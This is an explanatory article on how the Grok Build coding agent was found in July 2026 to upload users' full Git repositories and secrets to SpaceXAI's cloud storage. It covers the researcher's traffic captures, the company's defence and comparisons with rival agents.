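# Grok Build's upload of users' code and Elon Musk's pledge to delete it

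## What happened in July 2026

Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read and change a user's software. Users operate it by typing commands in a command-line interface (CLI). It is made by SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and formerly an independent company called xAI. In July 2026, a researcher publishing as cereblab showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026) that the program was copying users' entire code repositories, including old versions and deleted files, to cloud storage the company controlled. It did this even when the user had told it not to open any files.

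By Monday 13 July, SpaceXAI had disabled the uploads through a change on its own servers. Musk, its chief executive, promised the same day to delete all the user data the company had received up to then, and on 15 July SpaceXAI published the program's source code. The company maintains that it respected users' privacy choices from the start, but cereblab's tests cast doubt on this. No independent audit had confirmed the deletion when TNW reported on the affair in *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*.

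### What a coding agent sends and what a repository holds

A coding agent combines a program on the user's computer, which can open files, edit them and run commands, with a model that decides what to do. The model usually runs in a data centre, because large models need hardware that few people own. When the user types a request, the local program sends it to the model with the text of the files that seem relevant. The model returns an edit or a command, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

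Any cloud coding agent must send some code to its server in order to act on it, as cereblab acknowledges. A developer who asks an agent to fix one function will expect it to send that function and probably a few files around it. Grok Build sent such code through what may be called the model channel, which carries prompts and opened files. But cereblab also found a separate storage channel, through which the program sent archives and repository copies to the company's storage, including files that the model had never opened.

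Git is a program that tracks the files in a project folder, called a repository. Each time a programmer commits, or saves a checkpoint, Git stores that version of the files and keeps all the earlier ones. This record, called the Git history, lets a team find out who changed a line two years ago or bring back a feature that somebody removed by mistake. It also lets anyone who has a copy recover files that were later deleted from the current version.

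Grok Build uploaded users' code as git bundles. A git bundle is a single file that contains a repository's tracked files and their history, and anyone who receives it can rebuild the repository with one command. The researcher cereblab intercepted a bundle as it was being uploaded and confirmed what it contained by rebuilding the repository.

For many developers, source code is less sensitive than the secrets stored with it. A secret is a password, key or token that gives access to another system, such as a company's database or cloud account. Developers often keep secrets in a file named .env. Standard advice is to leave this file out of Git, but people sometimes commit it by mistake, and a copy stays in the Git history even after they delete the file. A leaked secret works until its owner replaces it. Axios warned in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*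 that developers might have to replace their credentials whatever SpaceXAI did with the files, because deleting them would not undo the exposure.

The copies went to grok-code-session-traces, a bucket (a named container for files) that SpaceXAI rented in Google Cloud Storage. As the customer, SpaceXAI controlled what went into the bucket, who could read the files and how long they stayed there.

Much of the later argument depends on the differences between sending code to a company, retention (keeping the code after the request it served is finished), and training a model on it. cereblab measured the upload and the server's acceptance of it, and states that none of the tests proves that the company trained on anyone's code.

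### Grok Build and its owner

xAI announced Grok Build on 14 May 2026, in a post that LatestLY's *Grok Build* (2026) reproduces. It was an early beta, a version that a company releases while still testing it, and xAI said that it would improve the model and the product on the basis of users' feedback. Only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy could use it at first. They paid $300 a month, according to Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*, which presented the tool as a competitor to Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. xAI was late to this market. Musk had already admitted that the company had fallen behind its rivals in coding, as Chatly noted in *xAI Launches Grok Build in Early Beta*.

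Grok Build began with a small group of high-paying customers but became available to almost anyone within two months, shortly before cereblab looked at its traffic. On 25 May xAI opened the beta to everyone with a SuperGrok or X Premium+ subscription, as The Tech Outlook reported in *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026). By July people without a subscription could also try it up to a limit. One of cereblab's test runs, for example, ended with a message that the account had used up its free allowance.

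It is unknown how many of these people had code uploaded to the bucket, or when the uploads began. cereblab tested only version 0.2.93, in July. Axios listed the number of affected users and the range of affected versions among the open questions.

In the readme file for *Grok Build*, SpaceXAI describes the program as a terminal-based agent that can edit files, run shell commands, search the web and manage long-running tasks. A terminal is the text window in which programmers type commands. An agent that runs there works with the user's permissions, in whatever folder the user starts it. Most people start it inside a project, but some start it in their home directory, which holds all their files on the machine. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes one such user who reported seeing the program upload SSH keys (which give access to remote computers), a password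 manager's database, documents and photos.

Chatly dates SpaceX's acquisition of xAI to February 2026, three months before the launch. The launch posts in May still came from an account named xAI. The company now uses the name SpaceXAI on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but its page address there still contains "xai". Headlines about the same event therefore use both names, xAI and SpaceXAI, for the same company.

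### From the first report to the release of the code

cereblab published the analysis on GitHub over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The exact day depends on whom one reads. The Stack, in *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, gives Saturday, which was the 11th. TNW gives the 12th, and so does the British technology site The Register, in a passage that Slashdot quoted in *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. The Verge, in *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase*, has Monday the 13th.

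Sunday 12 July is the best-supported date for the first publication of cereblab's analysis. The Saturday date may come from another time zone or an earlier version of the analysis. The text was evidently written in stages, since it retracts one early conclusion and describes a gap in the evidence that a later test closed. Monday is too late if Axios is right that the researcher reported the uploads "over the weekend". The Verge's Monday date most likely refers to cereblab's follow-up tests, which took place that day.

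Those tests showed that the uploads had stopped. SpaceXAI's servers were now sending the program the setting `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and it no longer started copying repositories. This setting is a server-side flag, a value the company can change on its own computers to alter how every installed copy of the program behaves the next time it connects. Axios pointed out that nobody had to install an update. The same day, GitHub user wetlink reported in a comment under cereblab's analysis that the remote setting for uploads was off on another machine too.

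Outsiders saw on 13 July that uploads were off, but the uploads may have stopped some hours earlier. SpaceXAI says that it disabled default retention for all Grok Build users from 12 July. Retention concerns what the company keeps, and users' code could in principle still travel to the server with retention disabled, so the statement does not establish when the uploads stopped.

SpaceXAI also said publicly on the Monday that it kept no code from customers with zero data retention, an arrangement for business teams under which the company promises to store nothing. It told everyone else that they could turn retention off with the /privacy command. According to *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, this statement came some hours before cereblab confirmed that the uploads had stopped. Two members of SpaceXAI's technical staff, Andrew Milich and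 Jason Ginsberg, repeated the assurances to angry developers on X. Musk made his pledge in a reply to Milich.

Axios dates the pledge to Monday 13 July. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), an article for readers in China, gives 14 July, probably because Monday afternoon in America is already Tuesday in Beijing. There is no sign of a second pledge in the autumn. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), published by the automated site The Stochastic Parrot, is dated 4 October, but it retells the July events from eight earlier sources.

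On 14 July cereblab added a note to the top of the analysis, saying that the company had disabled the upload and that Musk had committed to deleting the uploaded code, though deletion was "not yet confirmed complete". cereblab had also tested the /privacy command and found that it controls what the company retains but does not block what the program sends. By then the story had reached the wider technology press. Axios published an account that day, as did The Hacker News in *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026).

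On Wednesday 15 July, SpaceXAI released the whole Grok Build codebase under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Willison reported the release a few hours later. According to Huxiu, Musk had announced it along with the deletion, to strengthen trust in the product, and had said it would come after a check for security holes. In a longer statement issued with the code, SpaceXAI acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default from users without a zero-retention arrangement, and said it was now deleting that data.

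CyberInsider wrongly wrote in *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* that the company had not publicly addressed the controversy before Wednesday. Axios quotes a statement the company made that Monday. The company's admission about the default was new on Wednesday.

### Who found what

The security researcher cereblab discovered the uploads. The Register credited cereblab, and The Verge, through which many general readers heard of the practice, credited The Register. Axios also attributed the finding to a security researcher. SpaceXAI changed course after cereblab published the finding and developers reacted over the following day. The uploads were already off when The Verge wrote about them, as it reported in its opening sentence.

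Most of the articles rest on one person's captures from one version of the program on one computer, so their number is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The independent support is thinner. wetlink examined an identical copy of version 0.2.93 on a second machine and found 339 entries for queued repository uploads in the program's own log. Two users told The Stack that their logs showed what they believed to be private repositories leaving their machines. These logs are weaker evidence than an intercepted bundle, because a queue entry shows only that the program scheduled an upload, which may not have arrived. For the same reason, cereblab does not count the program's upload queue as evidence.

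Some details also changed in press coverage. In a session with a 12-gigabyte test repository, cereblab logged 5.10 gibibytes on the storage channel and 192 kilobytes on the model channel, a ratio of about 27,800 to one. Axios reported this as "about 26,000 times more data than was needed", probably because it read gibibytes as the slightly smaller gigabytes. The two ratios are of the same order of magnitude. Axios also described the 192 kilobytes as the amount the coding task required, but the figure is the amount the model channel carried in that session, and cereblab had not recorded the prompt. The Decoder's article *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* credited the finding to "users" and did not mention cereblab.

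The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the case in its AI incident monitor. *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* classes it as an AI incident, meaning that harm has already occurred. The entry reports no tests beyond cereblab's. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD cautions that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

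## The researchers' case: what the captured traffic shows

The case against SpaceXAI rests mainly on network traffic that cereblab recorded from a running copy of Grok Build. The recordings are stronger evidence than the press reports based on them, because cereblab kept some of the uploaded files and could open them. cereblab also describes its methods in enough detail for readers to tell which claims rest on direct evidence and which are inferences.

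### How cereblab recorded the traffic

Like nearly all internet programs, Grok Build encrypts what it sends, so someone watching the connection can see where the data goes and how much there is but cannot read it. To read it, cereblab used an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between another program and the internet and decrypts the traffic passing through. The researcher installed a free proxy called mitmproxy, set the Mac to trust the security certificate mitmproxy had generated, and used a setting to route Grok Build's traffic through the proxy. Grok Build did not use certificate pinning, a defence in which a program accepts only its maker's own certificates, so it accepted the proxy's certificate as if it came from the company's server.

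For each request, the proxy recorded the destination, the size and the server's reply. It also saved the contents of requests to xAI's servers. A reply with the code 200 shows that the server accepted the upload.

cereblab ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an Apple processor, using an ordinary consumer login. The analysis gives the program's SHA-256 hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. This is how wetlink could tell that the copy on the second machine was identical.

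The test files contained canaries, made-up strings that exist nowhere else. If a canary appears in a captured request, the file that held it has left the computer. cereblab put canaries in source files and in a fake secrets file with an invented API key and database password, so the tests exposed no real credentials.

In an earlier test, cereblab had used nettop, a Mac tool that counts the data each process sends, but had watched only one Grok Build process. Because that process sent less than a megabyte, the researcher wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing and that the program deleted the files locally. A separate process handled the uploads, and some of the data could go straight to Google's servers, a route cereblab was not monitoring. The researcher retracted the conclusion, which had favoured xAI by making the program look harmless, after the proxy recorded the uploads.

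### What each channel carried

The model channel sent data to `/v1/responses`, and the storage channel sent data to `/v1/storage` on the same server. The storage channel carried copies of the repository and compressed archives of the session. The program also sent usage data to Mixpanel, an analytics company, but cereblab does not report finding code in that data.

To see how Grok Build treated secrets, cereblab had it read a repository that included the .env file of fake secrets. The proxy captured a 48,070-byte request to the Grok 4.5 model that contained the key and the password verbatim. The canaries from the other files also appeared in the model channel.

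The same secrets were in a session archive that the program had prepared for the storage channel. cereblab copied this archive from the upload queue, a folder where Grok Build puts files before sending them, and unpacked it. This evidence is slightly less direct than the contents of an intercepted upload, because it combines the contents of a waiting file with a log of uploads that the server accepted. The archive is still more troubling than the text sent to the model, because an agent has to send a file's text to the model to work on it but doesn't have to put that text into storage.

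cereblab's complaint is that the program did not redact the secrets, meaning that it did not mask them before sending the file. The test has a limit, which the analysis states. Real keys often have a recognisable format, such as the prefix "sk-", and masking software may look for it. The fake secrets had no such format. Grok Build therefore sent this .env file unmasked, but it might have masked a more realistic key.

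Much of the anger concerned the storage channel. In *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely Orosz accepts that every coding agent sends the model some of the code it reads. He objects to copying the whole codebase and sees no good reason to upload the Git history. But he also writes that Grok Build sent .env files "unencrypted", which is misleading. The connection was encrypted, so cereblab needed a proxy and a trusted certificate to read the traffic. Encryption kept anyone listening on the network from reading the secrets, though the company could read them when they arrived. The captures don't show how the company protected the files in its bucket.

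### The prompt to read nothing

cereblab next tested whether the program sent files that the agent had not opened. In an early run, the prompt told the agent to reply OK and read no files. The researcher then searched the captured requests for the canary from an unread file and did not find it. This shows that the file did not go through the model channel. It says little about the storage channel, because a text search cannot find a string inside a compressed archive, and cereblab could not unpack the captured piece of the repository copy.

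In another run, on a real software project, cereblab copied a manifest, a list of files that the program had prepared for upload. The list included a canary file that the agent had never opened, and the accompanying data named destinations in the bucket grok-code-session-traces. But the account reached its usage limit before the program could upload the files' contents.

cereblab upgraded the account to SuperGrok, which lifted the limit, and ran the decisive test on the same project. A file named `never_read_canary.txt` held a new canary. The prompt told the agent to reply OK and not to read or open any files. Grok Build sent a git bundle of 152,102 bytes through the storage channel, and the server accepted it. cereblab saved the bundle and ran `git clone` on it, the ordinary command for copying a repository. This rebuilt 47 files and the project's history of four commits. The canary was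 there, word for word, in a file that the agent had been told to leave alone.

The researcher then repeated the test on an unrelated project, a small web service. Grok Build uploaded a 31,743-byte bundle, and cloning it recovered that project's unread canary. In the first of these tests, the upload went ahead even though the "Improve the model" setting was off.

These two bundles are the strongest evidence in the case because the unread files came from the captured uploads themselves, so the finding does not depend on the size of an upload or on names in the program's code. However, both bundles come from small repositories belonging to one person. In addition, cereblab does not explain why its analysis describes the first project as having 298 files in the manifest run when the bundle held 47. Files that Git did not track, such as downloaded libraries, could account for the difference.

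### The 12-gigabyte test

Both bundles were tiny. To find out whether Grok Build would also upload a large repository, cereblab made test repositories of increasing size and filled them with incompressible data, so that each upload would be about as large as the files in it.

| Repository size | What cereblab saw the program upload | Log kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of about 50 MB | No |
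| About 600 MB | Dozens of chunks of about 7.5 MB | No |
| About 3 GB | Parts of 50 MB, sent directly to Google's storage | No |
| About 12 GB | 73 chunks of about 75 MB, before cereblab stopped the recording | Yes |

Only the log of the largest test survives. cereblab watched the other uploads live but did not keep the records, and the usage limit then made the tests hard to repeat. The 64 MB repository produced an upload of only about 50 MB, and cereblab does not explain why. The smaller tests suggest that uploads grew with the repository, but nobody else can check their results.

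In the 12 GB test, the 73 large chunks totaled 5,476,083,317 bytes. The log also has nine small uploads and one request that checked which files the server already held. The server accepted all of them. The model channel carried 196,705 bytes over the same session, so the ratio of chunk data to model traffic was about 27,800 to one.

The model cannot have read the repository in this session, because 196,705 bytes cannot hold five billion bytes of incompressible data. The log records the size of each chunk but not its contents, so it does not by itself prove what the chunks were. cereblab argues that only a copy of the repository could account for so much data, and the two recovered bundles make that hard to doubt. The researcher stopped recording while chunks were still uploading, so the test shows that at least 5.1 gibibytes left the machine, but not whether all 12 GB would have been sent.

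The arithmetic supports the explanation that the lower ratio in Axios came from confusing gibibytes with gigabytes. cereblab's figure of 5.10 gibibytes equals 5.48 gigabytes. Treating it as 5.1 billion bytes and dividing by 192,000 gives about 26,600, which Axios seems to have rounded down.

Neither ratio is a good guide to how much a typical user had uploaded, because cereblab chose the size of the repository and the ratio rises with it. With a 12-megabyte repository and the same traffic to the model, the ratio would have been about 60 to one. The bundle from the small web service was smaller than the single 48,070-byte request that carried the fake secrets to the model. A user with that project would have had all of it uploaded, including its history, in a bundle too small to notice.

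The traffic to the model in the 12 GB test is also a poor measure of how much data a coding task needs to send. The log has five requests to the model, and the server refused four because the account had reached its usage limits. Most of the 196,705 bytes may therefore come from requests the model never answered.

Large repositories could also fill the user's disk. cereblab found that the program placed copies of about 3 GB in its upload queue at each turn of the conversation. Under load, the queue could grow to tens of gigabytes. A user might have noticed the lost disk space before any network traffic.

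### A program uploading files, not a model disobeying

The Stochastic Parrot notes that the no-read test spread as a story about a model ignoring its instructions. The site objects that the capture shows an upload through a separate channel and does not show what the model did. That is a fair reading of the test alone, but the rest of the evidence suggests that the model had no part in the upload.

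The clearest sign that the model was not directing the uploads is in the log of the 12 GB test. The uploads continued as before when the server began refusing requests to the model, and cereblab counted 76 accepted requests on the storage channel at or after the first "too many requests" reply. In the early run with a similar no-read prompt, the unread canary did not appear in the model channel, as one would expect if the model had followed the prompt.

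A prompt is text for the model, but the uploader was ordinary code inside Grok Build, controlled by settings that included some sent by the company's servers. cereblab found traces of a component called xai-data-collector in the program, along with phrases such as "collecting workspace files". Nothing in the tests suggests that the prompt affected this component.

Many developers keep a file of instructions for coding agents in their projects, and some use it to place certain files off limits. These instructions may influence which files the model opens, but they could not have stopped the storage channel from copying the off-limits files. Only changing the program's settings, or blocking its access to the files or the network from outside the program, could do that.

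A second test, by a technology blogger, supports this reading. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished the blogger's account as *我只让Grok回复一个单词，它就把我整个代码库都偷走了* (2026; roughly, "I only asked Grok to reply with one word, and it stole my whole codebase"). The blogger had an AI coding agent build a repository of invented data, then asked Grok Build 0.2.93 to reply with one word and use no tools.

In the blogger's first test, the program uploaded no code. The server had already switched uploads off, and the program's log recorded that it had skipped them. This is early evidence of the switch-off, because the article appeared at 10 a.m. on 13 July in China, when it was still the evening of 12 July in America. The blogger then turned uploads on by hand and tried again. The model opened no files, but the program uploaded two archives of the repository, one from before the task and one from after,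 along with the conversation, the configuration and the logs.

The blogger had forced the uploads on, so this second attempt shows only what the code could do. The evidence for what it did by default comes from cereblab's captures. But the test clearly separates the uploader's behavior from the model's, because a model that writes only one word has no reason to choose files.

### Bundles, archives and ignored files

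The blogger's uploads contained compressed archives named `before_codebase.tar.gz` and `after_codebase.tar.gz`, whereas cereblab recovered git bundles. The same archive names appear in the log entries that wetlink described under cereblab's analysis, and cereblab also found `after_codebase.tar.gz` in the program's code. It is unclear when Grok Build used each format, or whether one upload could include both.

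The format affects which files could have left the computer. A git bundle holds only what somebody has committed to Git, including secrets that were later deleted. It leaves out files that Git has never tracked, such as a .env file named in .gitignore, the list of files Git should skip. An archive is a compressed copy of whatever files a program puts into it, so it can include untracked files.

The Hacker News reported that the bundle left out files that Git ignored and that had never been committed. That follows from how bundles work, but Grok Build also sent data outside the bundle. cereblab did not test ignored files and makes no claim about them. If the agent opened an ignored .env file, its text would have gone to the model like any other file's. Neither wetlink nor the blogger reports whether the archives contained ignored files. Developers who had kept secrets out of Git were probably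 better protected than those who had not, but they could not safely assume that the secrets had stayed on their machines.

In the blogger's test, Grok Build also uploaded files from outside the repository. According to 虎嗅网, these included Claude Code settings, general instructions for coding agents, and more than 30 "skill" files, which teach an agent how to do particular tasks. The blogger had filled the repository with fake data to avoid exposing anything, but one of the uploaded settings files contained a working API key for a service run by the Chinese company Baidu.

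According to the article, Grok Build looks for Claude Code's configuration when it starts, so that people who switch from one tool to the other can keep their settings. The uploader then collects every file the program has read, wherever it is on the disk, and marks these extras "supplemental". cereblab's captured data fits this account, since some destinations in the bucket include a folder called "supplemental". Still, the finding comes from a single test with uploads forced on. If the default uploads worked the same way, even a user with no secrets in the repository could have sent the company one from elsewhere on the disk just by starting the program.

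### Reports from home directories

The most serious reports concern people who started Grok Build in their home directory, which can contain far more than one project. The 339 queued uploads in wetlink's log, posted under cereblab's analysis, covered four repositories. In one session, the program had recorded the user's entire home directory as the repository.

The other report comes from a user whom Willison (2026) quotes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. The user reported seeing the program upload SSH keys and a password manager's database. Exposing these files would be worse than exposing most source code. A password manager normally encrypts its database, but somebody with a copy can keep guessing the master password for as long as they like.

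Neither report includes a captured upload. One is based on queue entries and the other on the user's own description, but both are plausible. A home directory is not usually a Git repository, so the program could not normally have packed it as a bundle, but it could have put the files in an archive, and wetlink's log lists archives. Size would not have been much of an obstacle either. The server accepted more than five gibibytes in cereblab's largest test, and the settings it sent to the program allowed individual files of up to one gibibyte, which is far larger than a key or a password database.

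Two reports are too few to establish how many people started the program in their home directories. But they show that it is misleading to describe the affair only as a leak of source code, because the data at risk depended on the folder in which the user ran the command.

### What happened after the files arrived

The proxy recorded what left the researcher's machine and how the server replied, but not what happened to the files afterward. cereblab therefore leaves open whether xAI trained a model on anyone's code and, as The Hacker News notes, whether its staff read the code.

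Even the claim that the uploads were stored is partly an inference. The status code 200 shows that the server accepted an upload, but not where the server put it. The bucket's name comes from the program's code and from the file destinations in the captured data. During the 3 GB test, cereblab saw the program send data directly to that bucket but lost the log, and the evidence list has only an empty placeholder for it. SpaceXAI's acknowledgment that it retained data by default during the early beta largely resolves this uncertainty.

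cereblab is also careful about what the company had disclosed. The researcher found no description of the uploads in the installation script or the quick-start guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation and policies. This supports the claim that a new user would not have learned of the uploads while setting up the program. It does not prove that the company had never mentioned them anywhere.

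The 12 GB upload came from a free account and the git bundles from a paid SuperGrok subscription, so the practice was not limited to free accounts. cereblab did not test every combination of account and settings, and says some configuration might have prevented the uploads.

Others had very little time to repeat the default test. The blogger in 虎嗅网 believes that a test two hours earlier would have found the uploads switched on. Once the company turned them off, a new user could install the same version of Grok Build, follow cereblab's instructions exactly and capture no uploads. The evidence of what the program did by default therefore has to come from recordings made before the change and the logs that earlier users still have on their machines.

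## SpaceXAI's case: data kept for debugging during a beta

SpaceXAI did not deny that Grok Build had copied users' repositories, but it defended the terms on which it had kept the data. It said that the product was an early beta, that retained data helped engineers find faults, and that it never stored code from business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Everyone else could opt out, and the company changed the default after users objected.

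### The company's explanations

The first posts, on 13 July, dealt mostly with business customers. Axios quotes SpaceXAI as writing that for teams with ZDR "no trace and code data is ever retained". A trace records a session, including the user's requests and the commands the agent ran. According to The Hacker News, the company said it also respected ZDR when people used an API key, a credential that lets a customer's software call the model. Individual subscribers had the /privacy command, which the company said would also delete data the program had already synced.

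In a post that Gergely Orosz reproduces, Musk said it was "helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data" and that the company would appreciate users allowing it. He added that SpaceXAI always respected users' privacy settings.

SpaceXAI made its case most fully in a statement of 15 July, which Slashdot quotes at length. The company admitted that it had retained data by default and said it had changed this because of users' feedback. It argued that, with old data deleted and the program's code public, Grok Build "goes beyond other major coding products to protect user privacy". Users could run the program with their own model, without having to send their code to SpaceXAI. The company also offered researchers rewards of $100 to $20,000 for finding security faults.

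SpaceXAI does not mention debugging in the text that Slashdot quotes, so the explanation depends on Musk's short post. Musk wrote of retaining "some amount of data" but did not mention copying repositories.

### The beta and the business customers

Grok Build's beta status is a reasonable partial defence. Companies commonly collect more diagnostic data from test versions than from finished products, and xAI had said at the launch that it would use feedback to improve the model and the program. But people who expect faults in unfinished software may not expect it to copy their whole project, and there was no mention of this in the setup materials that cereblab checked.

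The timing also weakens the argument. SpaceXAI dates the end of default retention to 12 July, probably the day cereblab published. The end of the beta did not prompt the change. By then people without a subscription could use the program too, so the "early beta" was open to anyone who wanted to try it and was no longer a small test among volunteers.

The claim about ZDR customers is harder to judge. cereblab used ordinary consumer logins, so the captures neither support nor contradict it. ZDR did matter to some buyers. Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity names it as one of two reasons for adopting the Grok 4.5 model within hours, according to Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, which compares the privacy documents of five coding agents. Orosz, though, wonders whether Grok Build had many business customers.

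Even if SpaceXAI kept its promise to all of them, that would do little for the individual subscribers whose uploads caused the complaints, because they could not get ZDR.

### What before-and-after copies are good for

The debugging explanation is more plausible than many of the company's critics acknowledged. The log that wetlink examined listed archives from before and after each turn, which is one user request and everything the agent did in response. An engineer could compare the two archives to see what the agent had changed in the project.

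Suppose a user asks the agent to rename a function, the agent edits six files, and the program stops working. The conversation shows what the model wrote and which commands it ran, but that may not be enough to explain the failure. With the earlier copy, an engineer could restore the project, repeat the request and see whether the model made the same mistake. Comparing the two copies would show every change, including those made indirectly by a command such as an automatic code formatter. The engineer could then keep the case and rerun it on each new version of Grok Build to check that the fault had not come back.

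Keeping files the model never opened can also help with debugging. The agent may have failed because it missed one, such as a configuration file or a file containing a second function with the same name. Developers could not find the omission from a copy of only the files it read.

Some of the names in the program fit this account. The bucket was called grok-code-session-traces, and the server controlled uploads through a setting named `trace_upload_enabled`. Engineers routinely study traces to find out why a program misbehaved. The names suggest that the developers thought of the data as debugging data, though it could also have had other uses.

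The debugging explanation does not justify collecting these copies from everyone by default, because a company can wait until something goes wrong and then ask the user for the files. Anthropic's Claude Code works roughly this way, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Its automatic error reports contain error messages and stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. Claude Code removes file paths, email addresses and recognisable secrets from these reports before sending them. It sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code, only when the user submits a feedback report, and the user chooses whether the report covers the current session or the project's last day or week.

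An older traffic test gives that description some support. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* describes how a researcher at the network security company intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025. With its default settings, Claude Code sent almost a thousand telemetry requests (automatic reports on how the program is running), totalling 2.4 megabytes. Most consisted almost entirely of identifiers and technical details. This is a lot of diagnostic data, but it is not a copy of the user's project.

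### Git history, secrets and "some amount of data"

Git history and .env files can sometimes help with debugging, although Orosz argues that uploading them is "not, in any way, useful for debugging". A coding agent can run Git commands, for example to find out when a line last changed, and an engineer reproducing that session would need at least part of the history to get the same answers. A program can also fail because its .env file lacks a setting, in which case it helps to know what the file contained.

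But the objection holds for most of what SpaceXAI took. Few bugs depend on a three-year-old version of a file, and Git can export a project's current files without their history. An engineer can usually work from the names of the settings in a .env file without knowing the passwords. Grok Build could have masked the passwords before uploading, but it sent cereblab's fake one unmasked.

Orosz also objects to Musk's phrase "some amount of data", saying Grok Build "uploaded every last file it could find in your local folder". The captures do not fully prove this, because cereblab did not test files that Git ignores. But "some amount of data" still seems an understatement for a project's entire tracked contents and every earlier version of them.

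Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, made the complaint more moderately in a reply to Musk that Orosz quotes. Eklund, a self-described "huge fan" of Musk's work, accepted that the company needed some trace data to improve the product but objected to it collecting entire repositories with sensitive information in them. Eklund also guessed that the company had petabytes of users' code, but SpaceXAI has published no total.

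Orosz's comparison with Cursor is less persuasive than it first appears. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its maker now belongs to SpaceX too. To find relevant code quickly in a large project, such tools build an index from embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, which lets a computer search for similar ones. According to Orosz, Cursor creates the embeddings on the user's machine, sends only those to its server and stores none of the code. He asks why the Grok team did not do the same, or at least consult its new colleagues.

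Other accounts of Cursor differ. Arize reports that Cursor uploads code in chunks to compute the embeddings and then discards the readable text. It also cites Cursor's data-use page, under which Cursor may store code and train on it unless the user turns on Privacy Mode. Chaser Systems recorded Cursor 1.5.9 uploading full files, and then changes to them, even with Privacy Mode on. Cursor's server was therefore receiving readable code and not just embeddings, though the test cannot show how long Cursor kept the files, and the product may have changed since 2025.

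Cursor's example shows that a company can offer search across a whole project, and tell its users about the upload this involves, without keeping a permanent copy. However, neither Musk nor SpaceXAI said that Grok Build uploaded repositories to index them, and the example does not show whether engineers need a permanent copy to investigate a fault.

### The suggestion that the code was for training

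Many people suspected that SpaceXAI wanted the repositories as training data. This is conjecture, but understandable, because the same files would be useful for both debugging and training. A copy of a project, a request to change it and a copy of the result together make a worked example of a programming task, whether or not the agent succeeded. Git history adds a long record of how human programmers changed the code, which Orosz observes could help in training an AI model. We therefore can't tell from the format of the uploads which purpose the company had in mind.

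The "Improve the model" setting had no effect on the upload, which can be read in two ways. SpaceXAI may have wanted the code whether or not users agreed to training. Or the upload may have had nothing to do with training, so its developers saw no reason to connect it to a training preference. As cereblab notes, xAI's consumer policy allowed the company to use data for model improvement unless a user opted out, but that is not evidence that anyone used these repositories.

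Orosz, one of the company's harshest critics, ends his article by guessing that the cause was probably "a few engineers wanting to make debugging easier". That is also conjecture, but it is much the same explanation that Musk gave.

### Does Grok Build go beyond its rivals?

SpaceXAI's claim to go beyond other coding products refers to Grok Build after the July changes, so cereblab's earlier captures do not refute it. Whether it is true depends on whether one compares how much code the products send or how long they keep it, since a product can send little code but keep it for years.

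Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents and so has an interest in the subject, compared the documented practices of five agents on individual plans as of 15 July. It relied mainly on the companies' own documents, and also used cereblab's captures for Grok Build.

| Product | Trains on users' code by default? | Sends more code than the task needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No; the user chooses at setup | No |
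| Codex (OpenAI) | Yes | No |
| Cursor | Yes | Yes, for indexing, which it discloses |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | No |
| Grok Build | There is a setting, but the default is undisclosed | Yes, undisclosed, until the company turned it off |

The rivals' record on training is therefore mixed at best, and a user who kept every default setting would have given training data to three of the other four. Grok Build stood out in the last column. Traffic tests, which do not depend on companies' promises, support the same conclusion.

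After finding the uploads, cereblab tested three competing command-line agents. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage quota before finishing, so cereblab learned little about what it does during ordinary work.

The Stochastic Parrot published a later comparison of the same three tools on 4 October. The site ran each tool three times and searched every request for the signature of a git bundle and for canaries planted in four places. It found neither in any of the nine runs. A simple text search can miss a canary inside a compressed file, but the sizes of the requests make that less likely. The only large request outside the model traffic contained about 400 kilobytes of usage measurements from Codex and no file contents.

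The site is automated and lists as its judge Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, whose own coding agent was among those tested. Anyone relying on the result should want a person to repeat the test. The result is also narrow, as stressed on the site, because all nine runs used one prompt on one machine with default settings. The test resembled cereblab's read-nothing test, so it cannot replace Gemini's unfinished run on a realistic task.

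Chaser Systems had tested a more realistic task a year earlier. The researcher gave Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code a small Flappy Bird game written in Python and asked each to add a leaderboard that used a database. Gemini CLI sent the project's path and file structure with its requests, along with the contents of files it had read, and almost all of this went to one Google address. Codex contacted only OpenAI's model service. Claude Code's requests were much larger, mostly 200 to 300 kilobytes, because each repeated the whole conversation so far. The report describes no separate upload of the repository by any of the three. But these were old versions, and the game was small enough for an agent to read in full, so it was a weak test of whether they send files they haven't read.

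None of these tests is conclusive alone, but together they make it likely that Grok Build was the only one of the command-line agents to do this wholesale copying. SpaceXAI has since switched it off, so the company can claim to have caught up with its rivals on this point, but it is hard to see how it has gone beyond them.

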